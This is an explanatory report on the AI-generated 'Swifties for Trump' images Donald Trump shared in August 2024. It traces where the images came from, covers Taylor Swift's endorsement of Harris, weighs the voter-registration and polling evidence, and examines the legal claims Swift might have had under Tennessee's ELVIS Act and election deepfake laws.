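# Trump's AI-generated "Swifties for Trump" images and Taylor Swift's response, 2024

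## What did Trump post, and where did the images come from?

On 18 August 2024 Donald Trump, the former US president and Republican candidate in that November's election, shared screenshots of four social media posts on Truth Social, his own social network. The posts suggested that the pop singer Taylor Swift wanted Americans to vote for him and that her fans, the Swifties, were switching their support to him. Trump wrote "I accept!" above the screenshots. Swift had not endorsed any candidate that year, and most of the people in the pictures did not exist. On 10 September she endorsed Trump's opponent, Kamala Harris, and gave the fake endorsement as a reason for making her vote public.

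Trump had 7.6 million followers on Truth Social, and the race was tight, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported in *Trump posted a fake Taylor Swift image*. President Joe Biden had withdrawn in July, Harris had taken his place, and the Democratic convention was about to open in Chicago. Swift had endorsed Democrats before, backing Phil Bredesen for the Senate in Tennessee in 2018 and Biden in 2020, as The Daily Dot (2024) recounted in *Swifties for Trump is an AI fever dream*. "We will vote you out in November," she told Trump on Twitter in 2020. In August 2024, she had just cancelled three concerts in Vienna over a security threat, and police had arrested two people on suspicion of planning attacks in the name of the Islamic State group, according to the BBC's *Trump falsely implies Taylor Swift endorses him* (2024).

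Generative AI is software that produces new images, sound, video or text from a user's instructions. A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, video or recording of a real person doing or saying something they did not. By the summer of 2024, several large companies had restricted the images of public figures that their generators would produce. OpenAI prohibited pictures of candidates and celebrities, and Meta's chatbot refused a request for an image of Swift endorsing Trump.

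On the Wednesday before Trump's post, Elon Musk's company xAI added an image generator to Grok, its chatbot on his social network X (formerly Twitter). The tool was open only to paying subscribers and lacked most of the industry's usual safeguards, as The Guardian reported in *Grok doesn't reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content*. NPR tried it for *How AI-generated memes are changing the 2024 election* (2024) and got pictures of Trump and Harris holding firearms and of people stuffing ballot drop boxes.

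### The four screenshots

All four screenshots showed posts from X. The one at the lower left contained the image that most people remember, which showed Swift as Uncle Sam, posed as in the US Army's First World War recruiting poster, over the words "Taylor wants you to vote for Donald Trump." The user who posted it gloated that the left was "COMPLETELY MELTING DOWN" at every post about Swifties for Trump. The image was plainly an illustration. VERIFY (2024), in *Images of Taylor Swift 'endorsing' Trump were AI-generated*, pointed to the hat's cartoonish texture and to a hand that had distorted knuckles and was out of scale with the body. Tereszcuk (2024), in *Fact Check*, ran the image through the detection tool Hive, which rated it likely AI-generated.

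Another screenshot imitated a news item, with a collage of smiling young women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts beside the headline "Swifties turning to Trump after ISIS foiled Taylor Swift concert". The Vienna cancellations were real, but the shift in her fans' loyalty and the women in the collage were made up. CBS News' *Trump shares fake "Swifties for Trump" images* identified distorted teeth on one woman, a belt without a buckle, and lettering that ran flat across folds in the fabric.

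The two screenshots on the right contained real photographs of Jenna Piwowarczyk, a 19-year-old college student and Swift fan from Wisconsin. She told Reuters (2024) for *PREVIEW 'Swifties for Trump' creator, on why she wants him back* that she had bought a white T-shirt at Walmart and written "Swifties for Trump" on it in glitter. She wore it to a Trump rally in Racine, Wisconsin, on 18 June and met him there. One of the screenshots put her next to AI-made fans, according to Gizmodo's *Trump's Love of AI Slop Peaks With Taylor Swift 'Endorsement'*.

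Some early coverage missed that the images included real photographs. The Star's *Trump promotes AI images to suggest that Taylor Swift endorsed him* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report, described all the images as AI-generated. Robins-Early's *Trump posts deepfakes of Swift, Harris and Musk* (2024) did not mention the real photographs either. NBC Los Angeles's *Trump shares AI-generated images of Taylor Swift and her fans supporting him* (2024) gave a better count, with at least 15 AI-generated people and two genuine images, both of the same woman.

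Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, who analysed the images, called the blend of real and fake "particularly devious" in an interview for Chopra (2024), *Taylor Swift endorsing Trump is only one election fake*. Anyone who checked the photographs on the right would have found that they showed a real student at a real rally, and might reasonably have trusted the crowd images beside them too.

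By the definition above, only the poster is a deepfake, because only it attributed invented words to a real person. Newspapers tended to use the term for the whole set. The T-shirt crowds showed no particular person, but they gave the false impression of a popular movement.

### The accounts behind them

The material passed from X to Trump within about two days. Wisconsin Right Now, a conservative news site, posted Piwowarczyk's photographs on 16 August. On 17 August, @akafacehots shared the poster and @amuse shared the mock news item. Trump posted screenshots of both the next day, as DFRLab (2024) documented in *Fake it off*. Several large pro-Trump accounts promoted the idea that weekend that Swift's fans were changing sides. NBC Los Angeles reported that Piwowarczyk's own posts about the shirt had drawn fewer than 1,000 views before those accounts found them.

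NBC News (2024), in *The AI-generated Taylor Swift endorsement Trump shared*, traced the poster to a pro-Biden Facebook group of about 8,000 members in December 2023. In that version, Swift wanted people to vote for Joe Biden. Its maker, an artist and a Democrat who asked not to be named, had typed "Taylor Swift as Uncle Sam" into an image generator and added the slogan in Photoshop. The picture circulated among Biden's older supporters online, and the novelist S. E. Hinton shared it. About eight months later, @akafacehots, an account with more than 340,000 followers, posted a copy with Trump's name in place of Biden's. It is unknown who made the change, since the account did not answer NBC's questions. The original maker learned of it when an acquaintance sent him the altered poster and asked whether it was his.

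Grok's new image generator could not have made the poster, which is about eight months older than the tool. Much of the coverage linked Trump's post to the generator, which had been public for only a few days when he posted. It is less clear whether Grok made the images of crowds in T-shirts. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit, showed Chopra that Grok would produce a rally of women in "Swifties for Trump" shirts from a single plain sentence, but that does not establish that Grok made the images Trump shared.

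The mock news item bore a watermark, "sponsored by the John Milton Freedom Foundation", which The Guardian followed up in *How did Donald Trump end up posting Taylor Swift deepfakes?* (2024). The foundation was a Texas nonprofit, about a year old, that presented itself as a defender of press freedom. In its prospectus, it sought $2 million from donors to fund grants of $100,000 each for right-wing media personalities. Its tax records showed total receipts of between $0 and $50,000. It had a team of five in the Dallas–Fort Worth area and fewer than 500 followers on X. It was unclear whether all of its announced "fellows" knew of their fellowships.

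The prospectus listed Alexander Muse, a Dallas business consultant, as an adviser to the foundation, and The Guardian concluded that Muse also appeared to run @amuse. There was considerable circumstantial evidence for this. Muse used the account's name on LinkedIn, and the newsletter attached to the X account carried the same articles that Muse published there. The foundation's "fellowship chair" was Muse's daughter, a high-school student. Seven months later, Czopek (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, stated without qualification that Muse owned the account. By then it had 603,000 followers, including the White House press secretary, and Musk often reshared its posts. Muse did not respond to PolitiFact's messages.

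The Guardian called the T-shirt images "products" of the foundation, which may overstate its role. A watermark and a shared consultant tie the foundation to @amuse, but they do not show that the foundation paid for anything, and with such small receipts it can hardly have paid for much. That link does not extend to the poster, which came from another account and, before that, from a supporter of the other party. The evidence suggests a hobbyist with a large audience more than a funded operation, though @amuse sold subscriptions on X at $4 a month and could earn a share of the platform's revenue when its posts spread widely.

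### The satire label

Only the mock news item carried the word "satire". The poster, the only image in which Swift herself seemed to back Trump, had no label. The 19th (2024) described the news item as "clearly marked", while AP's *Trump's post of fake Taylor Swift endorsement is his latest embrace* mentioned a "small satire label".

Readers on X could see more than the satire label. In its profile, @amuse advertised conservative headlines with a dash of satire and AI. The account also said in a reply that its pictures were AI-generated, and it explained in later posts that it had meant them as satire. The screenshots on Truth Social included none of this context. A careful viewer there could still make out the label, which appeared on only one of the four screenshots, and infer that the headline was a joke. But the viewer could not infer from the label that the women were artificial, because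 people often write satire around real photographs.

The posts accompanying the images disagreed about whether the movement existed. The Washington Examiner's *Why Trump accepted an AI-generated endorsement from Taylor Swift* quoted @amuse as writing, "The Swifties For Trump movement is real!" Yet one of the accounts that Trump reposted had captioned its AI-made pictures by saying that no such movement existed but that there ought to be one. Czopek later found that @amuse had also posted graphics in the style of news stories, with disclaimers such as "accuracy confidence: low" in tiny type. Such a disclaimer protects the author against the charge of lying much more than it helps a reader who sees the graphic third-hand.

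### Trump's other posts, and his explanation

In the same few days as the Swift post, Trump shared a fake image of Harris addressing a communist rally beneath a hammer and sickle, and an AI-generated video of himself dancing with Musk. He also reposted a picture of himself riding a lion. According to NPR, supporters usually made these images and Trump passed them on. That same month, he falsely claimed that a real photograph of a Harris crowd was AI-generated.

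The lion picture could appeal to Trump's admirers even if none of them believed it was real. The images of T-shirt crowds, however, showed an ordinary scene that could easily have happened, and had happened on a very small scale in Racine in June.

Asked about the fake images, Trump campaign spokesman Steven Cheung did not address them, but told AP that Swifties for Trump was a "massive movement that grows bigger every single day." Some Swift fans did support Trump. Gizmodo counted dozens of TikTok videos in which fans backed him and hundreds in which they backed Harris, and NBC Los Angeles found little evidence that a notable number of fans were switching to Trump. "We don't need AI to show our support for Kamala," Irene Kim, co-founder of the rival group Swifties for Kamala, told NBC. That group had formed shortly after Biden's withdrawal and had more than 61,000 followers on X, with no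 tie to Swift or the Harris campaign.

On Wednesday 21 August, the Fox Business Network broadcast an interview in which its correspondent Grady Trimble asked Trump whether he feared a lawsuit from Swift over the images. "I don't know anything about them, other than somebody else generated them," Trump replied, according to the transcript in Mediaite's *Fox Confronts Trump Over Posting Taylor Swift AI Fakes*. He added that other people had made them all up. He called AI "always very dangerous in that way" and complained of fakes in which he appeared to endorse products.

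NPR took this as an acknowledgement that the images were not real, and it is hard to read it any other way. But the answer was wrong about two of the pictures, which were photographs of a woman Trump had met. He also gave it three days after the post, when the fakery had been in the news since Monday, so the answer cannot establish what he believed on Sunday.

Trump had reason to doubt that Swift had come round to him without announcing it. According to The Daily Dot, when Piwowarczyk met him in June, he told her that Swift was great and that he hoped she would not endorse "Joe". The Star reported that he complained privately to House Republicans that same month that Swift had not endorsed him in 2020. It is harder to judge whether he believed the crowds in the images were real. He had seen one home-made shirt at a rally, so he might have found it quite plausible that there were more, and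 the word "satire" was easy to overlook. 404 Media, in *Swift Could Sue Trump Under State Law for Fake AI Endorsement*, thought it unclear whether he knew that the images were fake. The person who wrote the labelled post believed that Trump had understood "the joke", but Trump did not say whether he had meant "I accept!" as a joke.

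## How did Swift respond, and did it affect voters?

Swift said nothing in public about Trump's post for more than three weeks. On the night of 10 September 2024, minutes after Harris and Trump finished their televised debate, she endorsed Harris on Instagram, where she had more than 280 million followers.

### The Instagram post

Swift wrote that she had recently learned that "AI of 'me'" endorsing Trump had appeared on his site. This had "conjured up my fears around AI" and about the spread of misinformation, she wrote, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Taylor Swift cites AI-generated images from Trump campaign in Harris endorsement* (2024). She concluded that she needed to be "very transparent" about how she planned to vote, since the simplest way to fight misinformation was with the truth.

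Swift chose Harris for reasons unrelated to AI. She said Harris fought for rights and causes that she believed needed "a warrior", and that the country could achieve more under calm leadership than under chaos. TheWrap's *Taylor Swift's Harris-Walz Endorsement Sees 400-500% Increase in Voter Registration* (2024) reported that Swift also praised Harris's running mate, Tim Walz, for his long support of LGBTQ+ rights, IVF and a woman's right to her own body.

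At the end of the post, Swift urged her followers to vote for whomever they preferred. She wrote that she had done her research and that theirs was up to them. She reminded first-time voters that they had to register and recommended voting early. In a separate Instagram story, she shared a link to vote.gov, the federal government's voter information site. She signed the post "Childless Cat Lady". CBS News' *Taylor Swift drove 405,999 visitors to vote.gov in 24 hours* (2024) traced the phrase to a 2021 interview in which JD Vance, who had since become Trump's running mate, complained that such women were running the country.

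Swift did not say where her fears around AI came from, but she had an obvious reason for them. In January 2024, sexually explicit deepfakes of her had spread from the message board 4chan to X and other platforms. X temporarily blocked searches for her name to slow their spread, according to DFRLab. Microsoft said it had strengthened the safety systems on its image tools, and the incident helped advance a bill to let victims of such images sue, which the Senate passed in July, according to TIME. The Trump images, which included a cartoonish Uncle Sam and smiling women in T-shirts, were mild by comparison. Swift's strong language in September makes more sense if she was also thinking of the January deepfakes.

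### Did the fakes cause the endorsement?

Swift wrote that the fake images had persuaded her to be open about her vote, but she did not suggest that they had changed it. The claim that Trump's post caused the endorsement therefore depends on whether she would otherwise have kept quiet.

Swift would probably have endorsed Harris even without the AI-generated images. She had endorsed Democrats in 2018 and 2020, and people who followed her expected her to do it again. In February, when Biden was still the candidate, the Yale political scientist Kevin DeLuca said in Harvard Gazette's *Who cares what Taylor Swift thinks?* (2024) that nobody in either party would be surprised if she backed the Democrat. That same month, Swift fans on the staff of the polling firm Change Research wrote in *In Her Political Era* that an endorsement of Biden was "not an if, but a when". The political scientist Erin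 Rossiter said in Singer and Kaysen's *Will Taylor Swift's Endorsement Actually Affect the Election?* (2024) that Swifties for Kamala had "fully expected this statement to come". Trump said the morning after her endorsement that it had been only a question of time.

The false endorsement may have helped prompt Swift to speak, since she had endorsed nobody in 2016 and had kept out of politics in 2024 until the debate, despite many calls to speak up. But it was probably not her only concern, because she could have corrected the record by denying that she supported Trump, without naming Harris or praising Walz's record on IVF.

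The fakes may have had more influence on the timing of her endorsement. PolitiFact noted that she endorsed Biden in October 2020, so her 2024 endorsement came several weeks earlier in the campaign. But she posted it within minutes of the debate and 23 days after Trump's post, which suggests that the debate determined the date.

The images clearly influenced the wording of Swift's endorsement. TIME argued that Trump had allowed her to present it as a moral obligation, as if misinformation had left her no choice. Celebrities who volunteer political opinions can be criticized for speaking when nobody asked, but Trump had in effect announced Swift's opinion for her, so she could respond as someone who had been misrepresented.

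### Visits and registrations

Swift's link brought 405,999 visitors to vote.gov in 24 hours, according to the General Services Administration, the federal agency that runs the site. The site had averaged about 30,000 visitors a day from 3 to 9 September, Scripps News reported, so her link alone brought more than thirteen times the usual daily traffic.

In *Taylor Swift mobilizes 3x more voters than Biden with Harris endorsement*, Berger (2024) cautioned that traffic to the site varies too widely to give a consistent daily average. Berger also reported about 726,000 visitors for "the eve and day of the debate". That total is hard to reconcile with those dates. The average up to 9 September was 30,000, and Swift posted at around 11 p.m. Eastern time on the 10th, so most of her followers' visits must have fallen on the 11th. The total more likely covers the day of the debate and the day after.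 If so, some 320,000 people reached the site without using her link, and the debate may have prompted many of them.

The "3x" in Berger's headline compares Swift's figure with the 109,208 people who used vote.gov in the 24 hours after Biden endorsed Harris in July. Biden had no link of his own, and both numbers count website visitors, not voters. Nobody can register on vote.gov itself, which directs people to their state's site. A Facebook post thanked Swift for 400,000 new registrations, but *Did Taylor Swift's Endorsement Of Kamala Harris Lead To 400,000 New Voter Registrations* (Mock, 2024) rated that claim false.

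A second widely repeated figure, a rise of 400 to 500 percent, came from Tom Bonier, an adviser to the political data firm TargetSmart. TheWrap's headline presented it as an increase in voter registration. But in the longer quotation in Mediaite's *'The Swift Effect'*, Bonier described an increase in people "trying to register", with 9,000 to 10,000 an hour "hitting our system". So he was counting attempts that appeared in one company's data, not completed registrations or visits to vote.gov. In the same interview, he also said the level was four or five times normal, which would be a rise of 300 to 400 percent.

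Vote.org, a nonprofit with no connection to the government site vote.gov, counted more than 52,000 registrations through its platform between Tuesday night and midday on Thursday, according to Michigan Public's *Taylor Swift's endorsement of Kamala Harris drives voters to visit vote.gov* (2024). Another 144,000 people checked whether they were already registered. After Swift's endorsements in 2018, the group counted 65,000 registrations in a single day.

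The number of these people who would have registered anyway is harder to estimate. One indication comes from 2023, when Swift urged her fans to register on National Voter Registration Day. Vote.org took about 35,000 registrations that day. It had taken 25,000 on the same day a year earlier, according to PolitiFact, so her contribution may have been nearer 10,000 than the 35,000 that news reports often credited to her.

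The best evidence on this point for 2024 comes from Colorado, where officials could track registrations almost hourly. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Colorado Voter Registration sees Swift Surges Following Harris-Trump Debate* (2024) reports an average of 1,604 online registrations and updates a day earlier in September. On 10 September, more than 1,000 people registered or updated their details during the nearly two-hour debate, before Swift had posted anything, and another 900 did so in the hour after her post. The debate had already pushed the hourly rate far above normal, to a little over 500, and it rose to about 900 after she posted.

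On 12 September, Meta put a registration banner on its social media platforms, and Colorado recorded almost 12,000 registrations and updates, more than twice as many as on the day after Swift's post. The banner also makes it harder to tell how much Swift affected registrations in Wisconsin. New registrations there rose from 2,176 per day before the debate to an average of 7,881 on 11 and 12 September, according to The Hill, but two-thirds of the two-day total came on the 12th, when the banner appeared. Swift had also repeated her appeal at MTV's Video Music Awards on the 11th.

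Swift's effect, whatever its size, did not make 2024 a record year for voter registration among young people. CIRCLE (2024), a research centre at Tufts University, compared voter files from 28 October with those from election day in 2020, a historic year for youth turnout. It found that most states had fewer registered voters under 30 than in 2020.

### Polls on the endorsement

Action News Jax's *New Yahoo News/YouGov poll* (2024) reported that in a survey of 1,755 American adults from 11 to 13 September, 8% said Swift's endorsement made them more likely to support Harris, 22% said less likely, and 64% said it made no difference. In a survey for The Economist a few days later, YouGov (2024) found that 11% of registered voters said it made them more likely to support her and 24% said less likely.

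Although the survey answers imply that Swift lost Harris votes, many respondents seem to have used the question to say whether they approved of the endorsement. Among those who said it made them less likely to vote for Harris, 92% in the Yahoo survey and 90% in the Economist survey already supported Trump, so Harris had few votes to lose in that group. Among those in the Economist survey who said it made them more likely to vote for her, 79% already supported her.

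The Yahoo survey found one group in which Swift could have helped Harris. About 12% of adults liked Harris, disliked Trump and were not registered to vote, and 11% of these said the endorsement made them much more likely to support her. If all of that 11% had registered and voted for her, Harris would have gained about a percentage point, which is a lot in a close race. However, they were only about 23 of the survey's 1,755 respondents, and they may not have registered, which takes more effort than answering a poll.

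Respondents expected the endorsement to influence other people more than themselves. In the Economist survey, 61% of registered voters thought it would help Harris's campaign. Rasmussen Reports asked 1,080 likely voters a similar question in late September (*47% Say Taylor Swift Endorsement Doesn't Matter*, 2024). Of these, 30% thought Swift had made a Harris victory more likely, 16% thought she had made it less likely, and 47% saw little difference.

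The polls show a much clearer change in Swift's own popularity. In The Economist's series, the share of Republicans who liked her fell from 43% in August to 26% after the endorsement, while the share of Democrats rose slightly, from 75% to 79%. The Yahoo survey, which ended on 13 September, already showed the fall among Republicans, so Trump's outburst against her on 15 September does not explain it.

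Later research found the same partisan divide. "Mirrorball Politics", a study by four political scientists published in *Social Science Quarterly* in 2025, used national survey data to examine how Americans felt about Swift. *Taylor Swift's political polarization Rorschach Test* (Elder, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) summarised the results. Democrats liked her far more than Republicans did, even after the researchers allowed for age and gender. Women born between 1997 and 2012 rated her at 55 on a 100-point scale, and men of the same age at 43. Apart from party, the best predictor of disliking her was hostility to women's advancement. The study did not test whether Swift influenced any votes.

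### Experiments, and the national vote

Polls like these rely on people to report what influenced them, which they may not know. An experiment avoids this problem by showing different messages to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers. Political scientists Allyson Shortle, Brooklyn Walker and Mark Harvey ran one on Swift just before she endorsed Harris, and they described it in The Hill article *Study shows Taylor Swift's endorsement may turn off voters Harris needs*.

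Researchers surveyed more than 1,000 people across the country between 19 and 27 August. They identified fans by asking respondents how often they listened to Swift and how connected they felt to her. About half the sample saw a picture of Swift with a nonpartisan appeal to vote, while the rest saw the same picture with an appeal to vote for Democrats. Respondents then rated how likely they were to vote on a scale from 0 to 1.

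Fans undecided between the candidates averaged 0.71 after the nonpartisan appeal and 0.40 after the partisan one. Non-fans and fans who had already chosen Harris or Trump hardly reacted. The researchers concluded that Swift's endorsement might lead some undecided voters not to vote.

That is a very large drop for a single picture to produce, and there are reasons to distrust it. Shortle and colleagues did not report how many undecided fans they had. If one respondent in ten was an undecided fan, there were only about 50 in each half, and a handful of unusual answers could shift the average noticeably. They also gave no margin of error. They compared two messages from Swift, so the result cannot show how either would compare with silence. Fieldwork began the day after Trump's "I accept!" post, when a false endorsement by Swift was widely reported. Her real post also combined the two appeals,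 naming her candidate and then telling her followers that the choice was theirs.

An earlier experiment in *American Politics Research* found a weaker effect, in the opposite direction. David Jackson, Anthony Nownes and Thomas Norton asked 770 students at a Midwestern university in 2023 whether parents and teachers should have an equal say over the books in school libraries. For half of them, the question attributed this opinion to Swift. *Taylor Swift's political endorsement* (Dolan, 2024) reported that adding her name reduced disagreement from 46.9% to 39.9% but barely changed agreement, which rose from 35.8% to 36.8%. Most of the shift was to neutral answers. The students were younger and more liberal than the country, and few of them probably had firm opinions on the matter beforehand, whereas most voters had firm opinions about Trump.

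National polls cannot separate Swift's effect from the debate's, because she posted so soon after it. YouGov had Harris four points ahead the following week, the largest lead for either party's candidate in its weekly poll in nearly a year, but 56% of those who had heard about the debate thought she had won it. *The Effects of Political Shocks on Aggregate Vote Preferences* (2025), a preprint based on more than 320 surveys, examined the debate and other campaign upheavals, including Trump's felony conviction and Biden's withdrawal. It found that all but one of these events had very small effects on the overall vote, and that partisans hardly moved.

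DeLuca had predicted something similar in February. Voters already knew both candidates well, and an endorsement that everyone expects gives them little new information. Swift was most likely to reach Democratic-leaning fans who had not planned to vote, but they were few and spread over fifty states. Trump won the election in November. If Swift's endorsement shifted a few thousand votes in either direction, the effect would not be detectable in the result.

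### Trump's replies and a second wave of images

Trump first responded on Fox News the morning after the endorsement, saying he was "not a Taylor Swift fan". He said she was very liberal, always seemed to endorse Democrats, and would "probably pay a price for it in the marketplace". Four days later, on 15 September, he posted "I HATE TAYLOR SWIFT!" on Truth Social. Swifties for Kamala announced the next day that it had raised more than $40,000 for Harris, according to Berger.

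Both campaigns marketed merchandise to her fans. Within 20 minutes of the endorsement, Harris's campaign was selling friendship bracelets like those fans wear to Swift's concerts, and it had sold out by Wednesday. DFRLab found that Trump's official store was selling a "Trump Era" T-shirt modelled on the merchandise for Swift's Eras Tour, even after he had declared that he hated her.

In August, X users replied to the original posts with their own AI-generated fakes, including one of Swift holding a "Trump won" flag at the Grammy Awards. Most attracted only a few hundred views. Fake endorsements were of little use after Swift made a real one on 10 September, and the new images were hostile and mocked her instead. DFRLab collected examples that showed her as a communist, or alluded to the false rumour, which Trump had repeated in the debate, that immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating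 people's pets.

DFRLab searched for social media posts that mentioned both "Trump" and "Swift" between 15 August and 16 September, and found more than 1.28 million mentions, with three peaks. The smallest came on 18 and 19 August, after Trump shared the fake images. Swift's endorsement produced a much larger peak, and Trump's "I HATE TAYLOR SWIFT!" post produced the largest.

The method somewhat favours Trump's outburst because it would not have counted posts that celebrated Swift's endorsement of Harris without mentioning Trump. It also doesn't distinguish people who believed the August images from people who laughed at them. But the ranking of the first two peaks is hard to dispute, and it fits TIME's judgement that Swift's reply had more impact than the fakes. By the morning after the debate, "Taylor Swift endorsement" was the second trending search on Google, behind "who won the debate".

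## Was the post illegal, and would it be now?

Trump told Fox Business in August 2024 that other people had made the images, but that would not necessarily have protected him if Swift had sued. Her best claim was under a Tennessee law that had taken effect only seven weeks before he posted them. That claim would have depended mainly on how far the First Amendment protects a candidate who shares a false endorsement. Election law offered her almost no help. More states have passed election deepfake laws since then, but most of them protect candidates and so would not cover Swift.

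### The ELVIS Act

The right of publicity lets people control how others use their name, image or voice. It comes mostly from state law, and states differ on what it covers. *A Privacy Tort Out Of Our Wildest Dreams?* (2024), an analysis of Trump's post by the Boston law firm Davis Malm, counted 35 states that recognise the right. In some, it applies only to commercial uses, such as putting a singer's face in an advertisement without permission. Ramsey's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2024) notes that California's statute also exempts uses in connection with a political campaign.

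Tennessee law gave Swift stronger grounds for a claim. Davis Malm thought she might be a resident of the state, though she also has homes in California, New York and Rhode Island. Tennessee's earlier law, from 1984, covered advertising, merchandise and fundraising. The ELVIS Act replaced it on 1 July 2024, and Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Tennessee* describes the new law as significantly broader. Under section 47-25-1105(a)(2) of the state code, anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that the person did not authorise its use, is liable. The text, in the Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 588* (2024), does not require advertising or a sale.

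Trump clearly made the images available to the public. He did not create them, but the section covers people who distribute a likeness as well as those who first publish it. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects people who share other people's material online. But it has an exception for intellectual property, and federal courts have assumed that Tennessee's right of publicity falls within that exception.

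Of the four screenshots, only the poster fits section (a)(2), because only it showed Swift. That section mentions only voice and likeness, while the Act's separate provision on advertising and fundraising also protects a person's name and photograph. The mock news item used Swift's name in its headline, and the T-shirts used a nickname for her fans. Piwowarczyk, the one real woman in the other screenshots, would have had to bring any claim over her own photographs herself.

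Trump could have argued that a cartoonish Uncle Sam is not a likeness of Swift. According to Right of Publicity Roadmap, the Act covers digital replicas, but it is unclear whether it also covers imitations that do not look authentic. Swift would have had a reasonable answer, because her face was recognisable and at least one federal court had applied the old statute to lookalikes.

Trump's knowledge would have been harder to prove. Swift would have needed to show that he knew she had not agreed to the poster, but not that he knew it was AI-generated. If he thought it was a real endorsement, he lacked that knowledge when he posted it. But if he left the post online after disavowing the images that Wednesday, Swift could have argued that he was still making her likeness available and by then knew she had not approved it.

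Section 47-25-1107 of the Act exempts comment, criticism, satire and parody, but only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment". The poster did not carry the satire label, and calling it satire would not have been enough, because a court would still have had to decide whether the First Amendment protected it.

### False endorsement and defamation

Swift could also have considered a claim under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. It allows people to sue when someone uses their identity in a way likely to make the public believe they endorse a product or service. *Who Owns an AI Celebrity?* (Cravens and Stott, 2026) gives the example of a Doritos commercial in which a hired singer imitated Tom Waits. A federal appeals court upheld Waits's claim because listeners could have believed that he had performed in the commercial or approved it.

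A false-endorsement claim requires a connection with goods or services, as Ramsey told the Senate. Trump's post sought votes, and Davis Malm considered its lack of a commercial purpose a serious obstacle to such a claim. Swift would have had to argue that a political campaign is itself a service, or that the post was promoting something for sale. People who sold "Swifties for Trump" clothing, which Davis Malm found on the online marketplace Etsy, faced a greater legal risk because Swift's company owns trademarks covering the use of the fan name on tops, jewellery and bags.

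Defamation was an even weaker option. Swift would have had to show that the false endorsement harmed her reputation, which would have been difficult when so many people knew it was false. The Supreme Court also requires public figures to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Davis Malm suggested that Swift could succeed by showing that Trump had been careless about the truth, but carelessness does not meet that standard.

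### Would the First Amendment have protected Trump?

Three law professors interviewed for Salon's *Deliberately designed to deceive* gave different answers. Mark Lemley of Stanford thought it "quite an easy case for Swift to win" under the right of publicity. He accepted that politicians generally have wide freedom to lie, but said courts give less weight to free speech when intellectual property rights are involved. In his view, the images were designed to deceive people about Swift's endorsement, which is what laws on names and likenesses are meant to prevent.

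Jessica Litman of the University of Michigan thought Swift had little to gain from suing, because the news media had already reported that the endorsement was false and nobody except perhaps Trump seemed to have believed it. Litman expected Trump to argue that the post was core political speech, and saw "a good chance that a court would agree".

Rebecca Tushnet of Harvard considered the question unsettled. Tennessee's law gave Swift a broad, possibly too broad, right against such images, but a political cartoon that nobody takes as fact is protected speech. Tushnet suggested that if nothing Trump says can be believed, as people often say, he may not have been fooling anyone, and his post would be hard to distinguish from a cartoon.

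Lemley seems too confident about the poster. It was the only image that fitted the Tennessee statute, but it also looked the most like a cartoon. The more deceptive images, of crowds in T-shirts, did not show Swift. Courts apply their strictest test to laws that restrict noncommercial speech because of its content, and Ramsey noted that such laws often fail it. However, Trump presented the poster as an endorsement he was accepting, which cartoonists who draw celebrities do not usually do.

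Earlier cases would not have settled the matter. The federal appeals court that covers Tennessee has sometimes asked whether the defendant turned a celebrity's likeness into something new. The image dressed Swift as Uncle Sam, which added something new, but the slogan it added was the false claim. Right of Publicity Roadmap warns that this test became less secure in 2023, when the Supreme Court narrowed a similar test in copyright law.

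Swift does not appear to have sued over the post. At the end of November 2024, Davis Malm still treated legal action as a possibility. Stereogum's *Taylor Swift Gets Her Songs Muted On Donald Trump's Troll TikToks* (2026) describes the fake endorsement and the quarrel that followed but does not mention a lawsuit. Suing would have kept the images in the news, and her Instagram post had already corrected the record.

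### Federal election rules

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, had been considering a regulation on AI for more than a year when Trump posted the images. In July 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked it to confirm by regulation that the existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covered deliberately deceptive AI content. The FEC received more than 2,000 comments. On 19 September 2024, a month after Trump's post, it voted not to start writing the regulation, according to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024).

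Instead, the commissioners adopted an interpretive rule that the ban applies whatever method a person uses, including AI and forged signatures. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024) describes this kind of rule as guidance that does not bind campaigns.

A binding regulation would probably not have helped Swift either. The ban covers only two kinds of deception. Candidates and their agents may not pretend to speak for another candidate or party in a way that damages them, and nobody may pretend to represent a candidate or party to raise money. The poster attributed a false endorsement to Swift, who was neither a candidate nor a party, and it did not ask for donations. Only Congress could extend the ban to false celebrity endorsements. *The AI deepfake election is starting to get litigious* (Walker, 2026) reported that Congress had still set no federal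 standard for political deepfakes in October 2026.

### State election deepfake laws

By June 2026, 31 states had election deepfake laws, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Twenty-eight required disclosure, usually a label, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas banned certain deepfakes even with a label (Kansas Press Association, *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle*, 2026). MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also lists Oregon among the states with outright bans. The total was still 31 on election day in November 2026 (Gardner and Cleland, *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, 2026).

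Many of these laws apply only shortly before an election. Trump posted the images 79 days before the 2024 vote. That is within the 90-day period that MultiState found most common, but outside the 30-day period that Texas uses.

A bigger obstacle for Swift is that many of the laws cover only fakes of candidates, as WashU Law's *Political Media* notes. Walker found candidates sending legal threats and filing complaints in autumn 2026, but all of them were objecting to fakes of themselves. Louisiana goes somewhat further and requires a warning on campaign calls that use artificial versions of public figures' voices. That might cover a recorded call in a fake Swift voice, but not a poster.

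Minnesota's law also protects people who are not candidates. The Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* makes it a crime to spread a deepfake without the consent of the "depicted individual" if the aim is to injure a candidate or influence an election. That person can ask a court to stop it. A first offence normally carries up to 90 days in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both.

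Even this law would probably not have covered Trump's images. It applies only to fakes so realistic that a reasonable person would believe they show something an individual really said or did. The poster was too cartoonish to meet that standard. The images of crowds in T-shirts were more convincing, but the women in them were invented, so there was no one whose consent Trump needed.

#### Court rulings in Minnesota and California

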